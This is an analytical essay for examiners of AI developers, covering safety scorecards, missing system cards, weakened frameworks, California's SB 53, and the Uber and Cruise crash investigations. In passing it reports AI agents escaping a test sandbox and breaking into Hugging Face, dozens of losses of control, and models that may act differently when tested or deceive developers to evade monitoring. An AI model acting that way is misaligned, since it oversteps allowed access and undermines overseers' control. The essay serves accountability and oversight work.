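OpenAI's 33% and 83% are compatible because a company can publish plenty of evidence about loose commitments and still have a framework that falls far short of an airline's. A reader's opinion of the company could depend on which number appears in a headline.

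None of the scorecards reliably shows what staff do. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations. In August 2025, the month the study came out, Reuters published the internal rules that had allowed Meta's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Reviewers for the July 2026 index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for its broad set of tests. Within days, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of those tests. The reviewers could not have known about the warning signs that OpenAI's staff had already seen.

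### When silence is a bad sign

A low score can mean that a company behaves badly or that it publishes little. Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public evidence, and reported that only Anthropic described a programme for catching disloyal employees. Microsoft probably has one too, and reasonably prefers not to describe its defences. Stelling and colleagues make the same point about frameworks, and add that a high score can also mislead, since a company can write excellent commitments and ignore them.

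Some companies say they do more than they publish, and the assessors reply that outsiders need these particular practices in writing. That is a good argument about accountability, but it doesn't make a lack of published documents evidence of recklessness. An examiner can send the company its ten lowest-scoring items and ask, for each, whether it has the practice and which document describes it. A company that answers promptly and names documents probably had the practices but hadn't published them.

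A company that promised to publish information and didn't has broken its commitment. Only one of the eight White House commitments, the one on public reporting, included such a promise, so a zero there is much worse than a zero for security. Scorecards can also omit companies that fail to publish. Stelling and colleagues scored only companies that had published a framework, which left out Mistral and five others that had agreed in Seoul to write one but hadn't. Their median score of 18% therefore makes the industry look better than it is.

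### Missing system cards

System cards are the clearest case of a promise to publish, and in 2025 three large developers released important models without one. Google, for example, launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its card weeks later, saying the first version was experimental. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1 in April, saying it was not a frontier model. Both explanations depend on a label the company chose, and a model labelled "experimental" can still be available to millions of people.

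xAI released Grok 4 in July without a card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues point out something worse. xAI's draft framework had set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4's results on cybersecurity tests exceeded them. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds.

Since January 2026, publishing late has carried legal risk as well as embarrassment. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model before or when it deploys the model. The report can be a system card. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved, according to Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*.

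The same duty covers a "substantially modified" version of an older model, but each large developer describes in its own framework how it decides what counts as substantial. A company that wants to skip a report can therefore still make an argument like OpenAI's about GPT-4.1. An examiner should read that part of the framework, then list the year's minor releases and check which had a report.

The leading companies now usually publish something on time, so it is more useful to criticise what the cards leave out. OpenAI published the card for GPT-6 Astra while the UK AI Security Institute was still investigating one of its results. In the July index, Anthropic got a B+ for sharing information, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a B-. These were each company's best or joint-best grade in any area. xAI got a D and Mistral a D-.

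### Rules that change when they start to bind

Safety frameworks are easy to follow while models are weak. As models approach a framework's thresholds, a company may have to delay a product or spend heavily on safeguards, and may rewrite the rule instead. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached certain red lines. Its reviewers called this "moving goalposts". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built anything durable to replace it.

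OpenAI added its best-known clause of this kind in April 2025. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The idea is that once a dangerous system is available elsewhere, one company's strict safeguards do less to protect the public.

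Anthropic already had a similar clause in the policy it used until February 2026. It said that it might lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did so, it would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. The February revision went further and removed the commitment to pause even if competitors did not, because Anthropic feared that pausing alone would leave careless developers in the lead.

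Critics object that if one company lowers its safeguards because a rival has none, a third can cite both of them, and the whole industry can end up with weaker protection although nobody chose that outcome. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has argued, however, that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. Others argue that rigid promises distort a company's judgement of risk, because honest testers know that a bad result would trigger drastic action.

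Both sides have a point, but the critics have the better case about the purpose of a pause promise. A company gives up little by pausing when its rivals pause too. The promise would have mattered most when rivals kept going, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for withdrawing it. Anthropic may still be right that keeping the promise would have made the world less safe, but outsiders have lost a protection they thought they had.

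Anthropic's change was larger than OpenAI's. OpenAI kept its requirements and described when it might relax them, whereas Anthropic gave up the commitment in advance, regardless of what rivals do. But Anthropic explained its change publicly and at length, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with revisions that xAI and Google DeepMind made without clear justification. For instance, Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI that doubles the pace of AI research compared with recent years, and the next version of its framework dropped the figure. That version also replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function", so outsiders reading it can't tell which body to hold to account.

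An examiner can judge whether a company changed a rule to escape it by comparing the date of the change with the date of the first test result that came close to the threshold. xAI looks worst on this measure, because it dropped its thresholds a month after releasing a model that exceeded them. OpenAI looks better, because it wrote its clause before it had classed any model as High. Anthropic is harder to judge. In the month it dropped the pause, it also argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research, based partly on a staff survey that METR later criticised. So the old thresholds were probably becoming hard to apply, but that doesn't show that Anthropic had crossed one.

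### What California's law adds

SB 53 makes some of these promises enforceable. Its strictest duties apply to AI developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. They must publish a framework, follow it, and review it every year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a revision like Google DeepMind's would now need an explanation. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

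The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). That is little for a company with billions of dollars in quarterly revenue, so bad publicity would probably hurt it more.

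The law prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, but this exemption does not cover the duty to follow the framework. If a court ever considers GPT-5.3-Codex, an honest misreading of its framework might therefore excuse OpenAI's statements about its compliance, but not a failure to comply.

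The law's main weakness is that companies write the rules it enforces. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, calls this a very low floor. The law also gives lawyers a reason to replace "will" with "may", because vague promises are harder to break. An examiner should compare the frameworks from before and after January 2026 for such edits, and check which document the company treats as binding. In December 2025, for example, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework that Stelling and colleagues found less comprehensive than its scaling policy.

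#### Incident reports

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), the report must include the date, a short plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file reports (California Governor's Office, 2025).

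OpenAI apparently had no duty to report the attack on Hugging Face, the best-known AI incident of 2026. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that California's law covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The second reason is less certain than the first. FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* gives part of the definition. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, which rules out the break-in. But a model's deception of its developer to get around controls or monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, as long as the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. There is an exception for evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deception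 of OpenAI. A lawyer could argue that the exception doesn't apply, but would still have to show that the agents had deceived the company.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considers it strong and that the work isn't finished. Because the law defines reportable incidents narrowly, an absence of reports is poor evidence of safety. Most of the 80 or more losses of control that OpenAI reportedly admitted to the Attorney General may never have been reportable. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures, which may reflect the others' lack of openness more than the safety of their models. The Office of Emergency Services' first annual report on incidents is due to the legislature on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions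 Code*.

#### Whistleblowers

SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out many others who might notice a problem. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. According to the text on FindLaw, developers must also send monthly updates to whoever made the report and give each covered employee a yearly written notice of their rights, which the employee must acknowledge.

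Greenberg Traurig (2025), another law firm, adds that officers and directors must receive quarterly summaries of the reports and the company's responses. By December 2026, three quarters had ended since the law took effect, so a director who has seen no summaries should find out whether staff reported nothing or nobody passed the reports on.

#### The state's lawsuit and OpenAI's request

In its suit over the Hugging Face attack, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI's public assurances that it tested models in secure environments with robust monitoring were misleading, because the company did not follow its own policies. The suit's title page cites state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. OpenAI's reply that the whole industry has this problem doesn't answer the allegation about misleading statements, which depends on what OpenAI said and what its staff were doing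 at the time.

In August, three months before the suit, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter, having lobbied against the bill the year before. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen their cybersecurity throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, as saying that the extra cost could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but that the safeguards might be necessary anyway. OpenAI had warned in 2025 that young companies, unlike large firms, often could not absorb such costs.

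OpenAI can legally bind itself to monitor models during training and testing without new legislation, by writing that specific duty into the framework it publishes under SB 53. The law already requires OpenAI to comply with that framework. An examiner can check whether OpenAI's next framework includes such a clause and whether the clause uses "will" or "may".

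## Applying the checks to two investigated cases

People who examine AI companies rarely see the internal records that would settle their questions, but investigators of two self-driving car programmes did. These cases therefore show what the five checks can find when an examiner uses all of them. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's programme was a deployment because its cars shared the road with the public, although Uber called it testing. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which General Motors (GM) mostly owned, dragged an injured woman along a street in San Francisco.

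### Six seconds in Tempe

The fullest account of the Uber crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB had the car's data, video of the person in the driver's seat, and company records.

Uber had installed its own driving system in a Volvo SUV. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March the car was driving itself at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit. An employee known as the vehicle operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, far from the nearest crosswalk.

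| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and labels her a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Labels her a bicycle, outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Labels her "other", partly in the car's path, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
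| 1.2 | Labels her a bicycle, fully in the car's path, and holds off braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow down gradually | Watching the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Car hits Herzberg at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

Whenever the software changed its label for Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as something that had just appeared even though she was walking steadily across the road. Its designers had also not included jaywalking among the things pedestrians might be trying to do.

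### The safeguards Uber gave up

Uber had a reason for each of its choices about braking. The one-second delay gave the system time to check that a hazard was real and gave the operator time to take over, although the system did not alert her when the delay began. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

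Uber reasonably worried that false alarms would make its cars brake violently when they didn't need to. Its cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed sudden braking.

The delay probably mattered less than it seems. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that the car would have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39 if the system had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake. That would have improved her chances of surviving, but the system had lost more than four seconds by then.

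The Volvo's own emergency braking would probably have helped more. It was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands. Uber confirmed to Streetsblog USA that it had disabled the feature because the systems were incompatible. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its braking avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had a reputation to protect, but Thatcham Research, a British testing centre, also found on a closed course that the car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed substantially.

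Within nine months of the crash, Uber had changed its radar frequencies, agreed with Volvo which system's commands would take priority, and switched the Volvo braking back on. The incompatibility was therefore a real problem that Uber could have solved earlier. Someone examining the programme in 2017 could have asked what a solution would cost and what would protect pedestrians in the meantime.

The answer would have been the operator. Until autumn 2017, each Uber test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record anything unusual. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, after a new tablet made the recording easier. The company told the NTSB that this allowed it to run more test cars. According to Fortune (2019), Cruise still used two people.

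People are very poor at watching a machine that rarely fails, and research cited by the NTSB suggests they get worse as the machine gets better. The operator had completed this route 73 times. On the night of the crash she was streaming a television show, and she was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, which was probably enough to prevent the crash or make it less severe.

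### The five checks at Uber

**Who decides?** Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division or formal safety plan. The head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. Uber described the move to one operator as an operational decision, so the person responsible for safety probably also ran the department that wanted the change.

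**What did the testers test?** Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The company used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met real ones. So the people who ran the training knew about a danger that the designers had left out of the software. An examiner could have established this before anyone died, and it is enough to call the deployment irresponsible.

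**What set the date?** The NTSB's report has little about deadlines. The closest thing it describes to production pressure is the wish to run more cars, so the examiner would next ask who had set a target for cars or miles, and what that person stood to gain.

**What happened to warnings?** Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. They dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. But managers rarely reviewed the in-car video unless someone had reported a problem, so the true number of operators breaking the ban was probably higher. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash. Uber had rewarded her for good performance a few months earlier.

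The Information reported in December 2018 that Uber executives and lawyers had also received a more direct warning, five days before the crash. Robbie Miller, a manager in the company's self-driving truck unit, wrote in an email to them that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February, and that several drivers did not seem to have been properly vetted or trained.

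Miller's figure implies about 14 damaged cars in a single month, whereas the NTSB counted 37 incidents in a year and a half. Both could be right if most of the damage happened while people were driving, because the NTSB counted only incidents in self-driving mode. Repair records would show whether it did. Uber could not have built a safety department in five days, but it could have stopped testing while somebody checked Miller's claims, or put a second person back in each car.

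**Did the company keep its public promises?** Uber had made few that anyone could check. Arizona let companies test self-driving cars with a person inside without submitting an application. The federal government had encouraged companies since September 2017 to publish safety self-assessments, and Uber published one in November 2018, eight months after the crash. Uber's internal rules, however, required drug tests before hiring, at random and after a crash, and the operator never took one, even on the night of the crash. The NTSB ruled out impairment as a factor, but the missing tests show that Uber did not enforce a rule that was easy to follow and check.

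### Probable cause and contributing factors

The NTSB separates the "probable cause" of a crash from the factors that contributed to it. In Tempe, the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and lack of adequate measures against complacency, which the NTSB called "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". The other contributing factors it listed were weak oversight by Arizona's transport department and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

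Quoting only the probable cause makes the crash look like one employee's fault, but the line about safety culture alone leaves out that the driver was watching television. The NTSB says it does not assign blame. The contributing factors are more useful to an examiner because Uber could have corrected them, and most were present on every trip, whoever was driving.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and started again that December, on a one-mile loop with a top speed of 25 mph. It put two people in each car again, removed the one-second delay, and installed cameras that alerted the driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also created a separate safety department under an experienced manager and let any employee report a concern and ask for testing to stop.

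The NTSB concluded that the new oversight of operators and the plan for a formal safety management system began to address the failings, but it did not declare these changes sufficient. It recommended that Uber complete the system, which the company expected to do by 2024. In December 2020 Uber agreed to sell the unit, so nobody knows whether it would have finished it.

### What Cruise knew by breakfast

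The Cruise case is mainly about what a company tells people after an accident. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her in front of an empty driverless Cruise car, which hit her at about 19 mph and stopped. It then drove about 20 feet with her underneath.

Exponent, an engineering consultancy hired to find the technical cause, concluded that the software had misclassified a frontal collision as a side collision. After a side collision, the car was supposed to pull over. It was already in the outermost lane, but the software failed to recognise this because of an error in its map, so the car drove on to find a place to stop. Exponent thought a human driver would probably have hit the woman too, but that an attentive one would not have driven on afterwards.

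Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told regulators. The firm's lawyers interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents. Cruise (2024) released their report in full and filed it with a state regulator. The report reconstructs the next morning almost minute by minute.

At 3:45 a.m. an engineer posted in a channel with 77 employees that the car had moved after the collision, and he confirmed to a colleague that the woman seemed to have been underneath. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting that discussed the dragging. Senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45 and decided not to correct Cruise's public statement. For much of the day, the communications team kept telling journalists that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman. The team had written this before learning about the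 dragging, but by then knew it was false.

Staff also prepared to brief NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. Their preparation notes describe the car's movement as the "Biggest issue candidly", but they planned to play a 45-second video and wait for questions. At the briefing, the video kept freezing, the officials didn't ask about the dragging, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it.

Much the same thing happened an hour later with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had granted Cruise its permit. Most of the Cruise employees who attended say Cruise played the whole video, whereas the DMV says it ended before the car moved again. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably tried to show all of it, but a forensic search of the presenter's computer could not confirm this. When Cruise showed the video to San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials that afternoon, the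 connection worked, and the officials asked about the movement straight away.

Cruise's written reports are harder to excuse than the frozen video. NHTSA's rules required a description of events before, during and after a crash, but Cruise's first report omitted the dragging. A paralegal who didn't know about the dragging drafted the report and sent it for approval to a group that included two lawyers who had attended that morning's briefing. Nobody discussed adding the dragging to the report. A week later, Cruise stated in a second report that there was nothing to update.

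### The decision to keep the cars running

The report covers the day's most important release decision in one paragraph. Early that afternoon, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether the company should take its cars off the road until it had a fix. Chief executive Kyle Vogt and his chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify pulling the cars, given their overall record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an extremely rare event.

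He had a point about rarity, since this was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles. But a rate based on one case is uncertain, and the true rate could easily have been two or three times as high. The overall record also did nothing to reduce the danger to the next person trapped under a car. The people who wanted to stop had to prove their case, even though GM had told its investors that safety would be "the gating metric" for Cruise's expansion.

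Cruise's cars kept running for three more weeks, until the DMV suspended the company's permit for driverless cars on 24 October, partly because it had not disclosed the dragging. Within days Cruise paused its driverless service everywhere, and in November it recalled 950 vehicles to fix their software.

### What Quinn Emanuel found, and for whom

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and wrote that there was "no captain of the ship". Different employees attended different briefings, some saw the full video for the first time alongside the officials, and Cruise's leaders disbanded the crisis team within a day. But the evidence did not establish that anyone had set out to mislead regulators. The best evidence against a cover-up is that Cruise sent the full video to NHTSA on the afternoon of 3 October,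 which would have been strange if it were trying to hide the dragging. The evidence for one includes the relief of two senior employees that the DMV had not noticed the dragging.

The lawyers worked for the companies they were investigating, which limited the report in several ways. Their instructions covered Cruise's disclosures but not the safety of its cars and operations. They did not interview any regulators. After Cruise cut a quarter of its workforce in December, during the investigation, some contractors declined to speak or did not reply, including members of the remote team that monitored the car. Fortune (2024) notes that the investigation never established what that team saw.

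Yet the report is harsh about the people who had been running Cruise. Its readers included the boards of Cruise and GM, which were already replacing those people, so a finding of leadership failures without deliberate deception may have suited the boards. This is only a suspicion, and the documents quoted in the report are valuable whatever the motive. *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* (Hill, 2024) reports that the company accepted the conclusions.

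Cruise's summary was more favourable to the company than the evidence was. When Cruise announced the report's release, it wrote that its car had "unavoidably" struck the woman, but Exponent had written only that the collision "may not have been avoidable".

Regulators and prosecutors went further than the law firm. Fortune (2024) reported in January that Cruise had offered $75,000 to settle with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulated its taxi service, and could face a fine of $1.5 million. The commission settled for $112,500 in June. In September, NHTSA imposed a separate $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete crash reports. In November, Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

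That admission is hard to reconcile with Cruise having made only a series of innocent mistakes. However, it was part of a deal that let Cruise avoid a trial, it concerned a written report whereas much of Quinn Emanuel's reasoning was about the video, and it doesn't show what any particular employee intended. Even so, someone who relied only on the law firm's report in early 2024 would have been too confident that Cruise had acted in good faith.

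### The two cases side by side

The table covers signs at Uber that were visible before the crash. Quinn Emanuel did not examine how Cruise had tested its cars, so for that company the table covers signs visible before it first briefed a federal regulator, at 10:30 a.m. on 3 October.

| Check | Uber, before the crash | Cruise, before the briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The head of operations doubled as safety manager. Visible to staff, and to any outsider who asked | Nobody was in charge of what regulators would hear. Visible to senior leaders |
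| What did the testers test? | The software had no allowance for jaywalkers, although the training did. Visible to engineers and trainers, if they compared notes | Unknown for the car. Some briefers had not watched the full video, as they themselves knew |
| What set the date? | One operator per car, so that Uber could run more cars. Visible to every operator, and to anyone who looked through the windscreen | A rush to correct news reports that blamed Cruise for the first impact. Visible to staff in the crisis meetings |
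| What happened to warnings? | Managers caught 18 operators using phones but rarely checked the videos. An email reported frequent damage. Visible to supervisors, executives and lawyers | An engineer reported the dragging at 3:45 a.m., and senior leaders discussed it. Visible to more than 100 staff |
| Did the company keep its public promises? | No published safety assessment, and drug tests that the rules required but managers skipped. The first was visible to anyone, the second to managers | A public account that left out the dragging. Visible to staff who knew about it |

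Outsiders could have seen more at Uber than at Cruise. A journalist in Tempe could have noticed that Uber's cars no longer carried a second operator and that the company had published no safety assessment, and then asked who was responsible for safety. At Cruise, nearly all the evidence was inside the company, where more than 100 people knew the important fact and none of them was responsible for making sure regulators heard it.

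### What carries over to general AI models

Examiners can also look for the habit of removing one safeguard because another still exists at AI developers. Uber's delay, the disabled Volvo brakes and the empty passenger seat each had a justification, and each left more to the operator. An examiner can list the safeguards an AI developer had a year ago, mark those that staff have since switched off or weakened, and ask what now provides the missing protection. OpenAI, for example, did not run its monitoring software on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

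Complacency is a problem with AI agents too, and may get worse. Many companies rely on employees to approve what an agent does, and as the agent improves, they will find fewer reasons to object and will probably read less carefully. Uber admitted it had underestimated how hard the operators' job was, according to Streetsblog USA. A developer can measure reviewers' complacency by slipping a few harmful actions into the queue, in a setting where they can do no damage, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

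The DMV's experience is a warning for anyone who reads a long system card, because a developer can publish a serious finding deep in the document, leave it out of every briefing, and later claim that it disclosed everything. A good question to ask at the end of any briefing is "What is the worst thing in this material that we haven't discussed?" Cruise's staff could have answered that question, since they had written down the worst fact before their meeting with NHTSA.

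Other features of the Tempe case don't apply well to general AI models. The crash happened at a known place and lasted six seconds, and the car recorded it. Uber was later able to run new software on a reconstruction of the scene and found that the software would have braked more than four seconds before impact. Harm from a general AI model may instead build up over thousands of conversations that nobody connects. Rerunning one of those conversations can produce a different answer, and the model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

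Investigators of both crashes could also ask what an attentive human driver would have done. Much of what a general model does has no such comparison, which makes it harder to tell a failure from a reasonable choice. The DMV could also halt Cruise's driverless cars in California in a day by suspending a permit, but the state requires no such permit for a chatbot.

Standards of candour also differ. In a commentary on the report, the software engineer Dan Luu argues that the conduct it condemns is normal at technology companies, and probably more open than at most large ones. This is one engineer's opinion, but it fits Cruise, whose staff took a regulator's silence to mean the matter was closed. AI developers mostly come from the same industry, so an examiner should not assume that their staff will volunteer bad news as an airline's would.

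Both investigations also depended on records that the companies happened to keep. Without the Slack messages and the notes from the NHTSA preparation, Quinn Emanuel would have had to rely on employees' memory and honesty. An examiner should find out early how long a developer keeps its internal messages, and ask it to stop deleting them as soon as an incident occurs.

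## Judging how much the signs prove

Investigators examined Uber's and Cruise's records because each company had a car that hit somebody. Most knowledge of warning signs comes from cases like these, which leave out the companies that behaved the same way and had no accident. If rushed work is as common in technology companies as Kroll and colleagues suggest, an examiner can't identify the irresponsible ones by looking for rushed work.

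A common habit can still be dangerous. Speeding kills people, although most drivers who speed get home safely. But knowing that a driver sometimes speeds is little help in deciding whether they caused a particular crash.

### The number that nobody has

This calculation uses invented figures. Of 1,000 releases, 100 are irresponsible. A warning sign, such as a shortened test, appears in 80% of the irresponsible releases and 40% of the responsible ones.

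| Releases | Irresponsible | Responsible | Chance that one of them is irresponsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| With one sign | 80 | 360 | 18% |
| With two independent signs | 64 | 144 | 31% |

So a release with the sign is still much more likely to be responsible than not, because responsible releases far outnumber irresponsible ones.

The 31% estimate depends on the two signs being independent, meaning that within each group of releases, having one doesn't make the other more likely. But signs often share a cause. For example, a fixed launch date can both shorten the tests and lead managers to dismiss warnings. Suppose that, among releases with the first sign, 90% of the irresponsible ones and 70% of the responsible ones also have the second. That leaves 72 irresponsible releases and 252 responsible ones, so the chance that a release with both signs is irresponsible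 is only 22%. Five signs caused by the same deadline may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

An examiner most needs the 40% figure, the share of responsible releases that show the sign. If it were 5%, one sign would raise the chance that a release is irresponsible to 64%, but at 80% the chance would stay at 10%. The overall share of irresponsible releases matters too, but it is the same for every sign, so it doesn't help to tell a good sign from a bad one.

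Nobody has this figure for AI developers. To get it, a researcher would have to read the files of many releases that caused no trouble, at several companies, and companies rarely open their files when nothing has happened. The researcher would also have to decide which releases were responsible without using the signs themselves. If a release is called irresponsible because its tests were short, it is circular to then find that irresponsible releases have short tests.

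Embedded assessors could start by applying the same checks to uneventful releases, but small samples will leave a lot of uncertainty. If four of ten responsible releases show a sign, the true share could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. In the example above, one sign would then raise the chance to between 11% and 42%.

A rare sign can be much stronger evidence than a common one. Suppose 10% of releases are irresponsible, and someone backdates an approval in 10% of those and in 0.5% of responsible releases. An examiner who looks only for backdated approvals will miss nine out of ten irresponsible releases, but a release with a backdated approval has a 69% chance of being irresponsible.

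### Knowing how it ended

An examiner who opens a file after a disaster also faces hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in a 1975 paper that a medical journal later reprinted (Fischhoff, *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, 2003). He gave students in Israel short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, with four possible outcomes for each. Some students read only the description. Others also read a sentence presenting one outcome, chosen at random, as the true one. Both groups then estimated how likely each outcome had been.

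Students who had not heard the result put the chance of a British victory at 33.8%, and those who had heard that the British won put it at 57.2%, the largest gap in the experiment. The average gap was 10.8 percentage points, but students who had heard an outcome rated it more likely in all 24 comparisons.

The result also changed which facts seemed important. One description said that British officers had learned caution only after severe setbacks. Students who believed the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. Examiners do something similar when they know an accident happened and search the file for a memo that predicted it.

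Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and the average gap fell only to 9.2 points. When he asked another group to guess the answers of students who did not know the outcome, the gap was 8.7 points. Neither fall was statistically significant, so an investigator who sincerely promises to ignore the outcome may be unable to do so.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures, although the failures are so similar in design that they may be the same study. Hindsight bias may be less dependable in short historical puzzles than Fischhoff found.

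An experiment on legal judgement comes closer to an examiner's work. In Kamin and Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), some participants decided whether a city should take extra precautions against a flood. Others acted as jurors after a flood and decided, from parallel evidence, whether the city should have taken them. Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) reports that 24% of those looking ahead wanted the precautions, against 56.9% of those looking back. Some of the jurors had been given instructions meant to counter hindsight bias.

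A bad outcome is some evidence that the decision behind it was irresponsible. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, criticises courts for failing to consider systematically what an outcome can reveal about the quality of a decision. Suppose 10% of releases are irresponsible, and serious harm follows 5% of those and 1% of the rest. Learning that serious harm followed a release then raises the chance that it was irresponsible from 10% to 36%. But this inference is mainly useful to someone who knows nothing else about the release. The harm adds much less once an examiner knows what the testers did and found.

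It is safest if a colleague who doesn't know the outcome grades the evidence first. For a famous incident, every colleague may already know the outcome, so the examiner can instead mix the warning with harmless ones from the same period, as suggested earlier for OpenAI's June alert.

### Safety surveys at nuclear plants

Researchers in older industries have measured some of these signs at sites where nothing went wrong as well as sites where something did. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) covered 63 nuclear power sites, 97% of those operating in the United States. At these sites, 2,876 workers used a seven-point scale in the summer of 2010 to rate their agreement with statements such as "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals". The researchers compared each site's average rating with 11 measures of its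 performance, in 2010 and again in 2011.

Sites with better scores tended to have fewer problems. Of the 22 correlations between the overall score and performance, 13 were statistically significant; chance alone would have produced about one. The significant correlations ranged from −0.26 to −0.45, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. For unplanned reactor shutdowns, the correlation was −0.37 in the year of the survey and −0.27 the year after.

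A correlation of −0.37 is respectable in this kind of research but far too weak to judge a single site. About 62 out of 100 sites with below-average scores would have more shutdowns than the typical site, compared with 50 if scores and shutdowns were unrelated. A poor score is therefore a weaker sign than the invented sign above, which was twice as common in irresponsible releases as in responsible ones.

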